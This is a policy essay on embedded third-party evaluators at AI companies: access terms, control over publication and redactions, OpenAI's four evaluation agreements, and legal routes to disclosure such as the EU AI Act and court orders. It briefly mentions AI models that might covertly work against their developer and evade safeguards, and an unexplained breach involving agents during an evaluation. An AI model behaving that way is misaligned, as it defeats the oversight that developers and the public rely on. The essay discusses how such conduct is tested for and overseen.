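Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedded evaluators. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. This could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators can't learn about these by testing the model. Apollo would gain work from such arrangements, but its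 point about timing is still correct.

In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This would show readers exactly what an audit covered. It would also give the developer some influence over the audit, since modest claims are easier to confirm.

More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose how much access they had. They say frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. By October the letter had more than 200 signatories,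 including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Reuters.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, before they had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to business customers, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. On a plain reading, this partnership would fail the letter's condition on other business. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical.

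METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to the conditions in the letter. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

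Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Clubic adds that the company generally tries to share such details when an assessment requires them. Most questions about a company's safety practices don't depend on the architecture. An interpretability researcher would need it more, unless she could use Anthropic's own tools to examine the model's activations.

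Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could legally end the arrangement.

The four agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November, whose terms thezvi quotes, vary considerably:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limits |
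|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, though a second assessment, of monitoring, is under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
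| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat system and may talk only to certain people. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they still had to. OpenAI describes this as a first phase, so later ones could still fulfil the promise. But four narrow projects don't add up to employee-like access, because an employee can follow a suspicion into a part of the company that nobody had thought to put on the list.

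### Who controls publication

Companies that share internal material have usually kept some control over what evaluators publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning text, and approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose.

In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new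 firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole texts. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic currently gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. According to Infobae, evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, also has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

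The companies argue for control on the grounds that an evaluator might take secrets to a competitor. They have discussed having their own staff watch evaluators at work and barring anyone from working at two AI companies at once. Redaction addresses a separate risk, that competitors will learn something from the report itself.

Evaluators argue that the facts companies want to keep secret are often the same ones needed as evidence. A person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A new training method, for example, may be both valuable to competitors and the reason a model has become more dangerous. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the organisation Humane Intelligence, also warned that evaluators know they give something up in return for access, even if nobody says so. METR's admission about its own drafting supports her warning.

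METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This assessment was separate from the embedded team's work. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

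Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR. This is a good reason to conceal methods but a weaker one to conceal the size of the speed-up, because a competitor can't copy a method from a growth rate, though it might learn from the figure that such a method is worth looking for. KSL reports that the redactions nonetheless also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

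The arrangement did let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also said that the company's public report understated the acceleration overall. Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone. METR acknowledged, however, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

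Under an unusual rule in the terms of its work at OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and makes it commit to specific statements. But if an employee reveals a problem and OpenAI won't attest to it, Apollo can't publish it without finding other evidence.

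### What the law can compel

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk at EU level, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

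The Commission could use these powers to settle some claims that agreements leave open. It could ask for the records needed to compare the file a company tested with the one it runs, and the company couldn't limit the Commission to seven questions.

The United States has relied more on voluntary commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how evaluators should work. The Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California. Goyal and colleagues explain that the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents involved in the breach were taking part in an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues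 also mention proposed federal legislation that would require audits of frontier companies.

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use automated tools to choose job candidates have had to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, which requires the tool's results but no understanding of how it works. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it gives employers considerable freedom to decide whether their tools are covered, but this freedom greatly weakens the audit requirement.

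Courts can order disclosure in lawsuits. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors who were suing it inspect training data in a secured room, on a computer without an internet connection. In a separate case, lawyers for The New York Times reported spending more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data before its engineers accidentally erased some of their results. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order two months later. Such access comes much closer than any published summary of the data to what a hospital would need to find out whether a company had trained on its patients' letters. But the hospital would first have to bring a lawsuit strong enough to reach disclosure, and it might have to keep what it found confidential.

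The EU Court of Justice considered a related right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data. If a firm claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A European consumer can therefore learn more about a credit score than Loomis could about the COMPAS scores in his sentencing report.

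The court also held that a complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be intelligible. It suggested that a firm might tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender that uses a neural network could do this without being able to interpret the network. It could rerun the calculation with the applicant's income raised from €1,800 to €2,200 a month and report that she would then have been accepted. She would know what might change the decision, although neither she nor the lender would know how the network had reached it.

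Disclosure works for a credit score because the question concerns one person and a short list of facts about her. A court could order the maker of an AI medical assistant to hand over every file, but auditors would still miss any preference in the system that nobody knew how to find.
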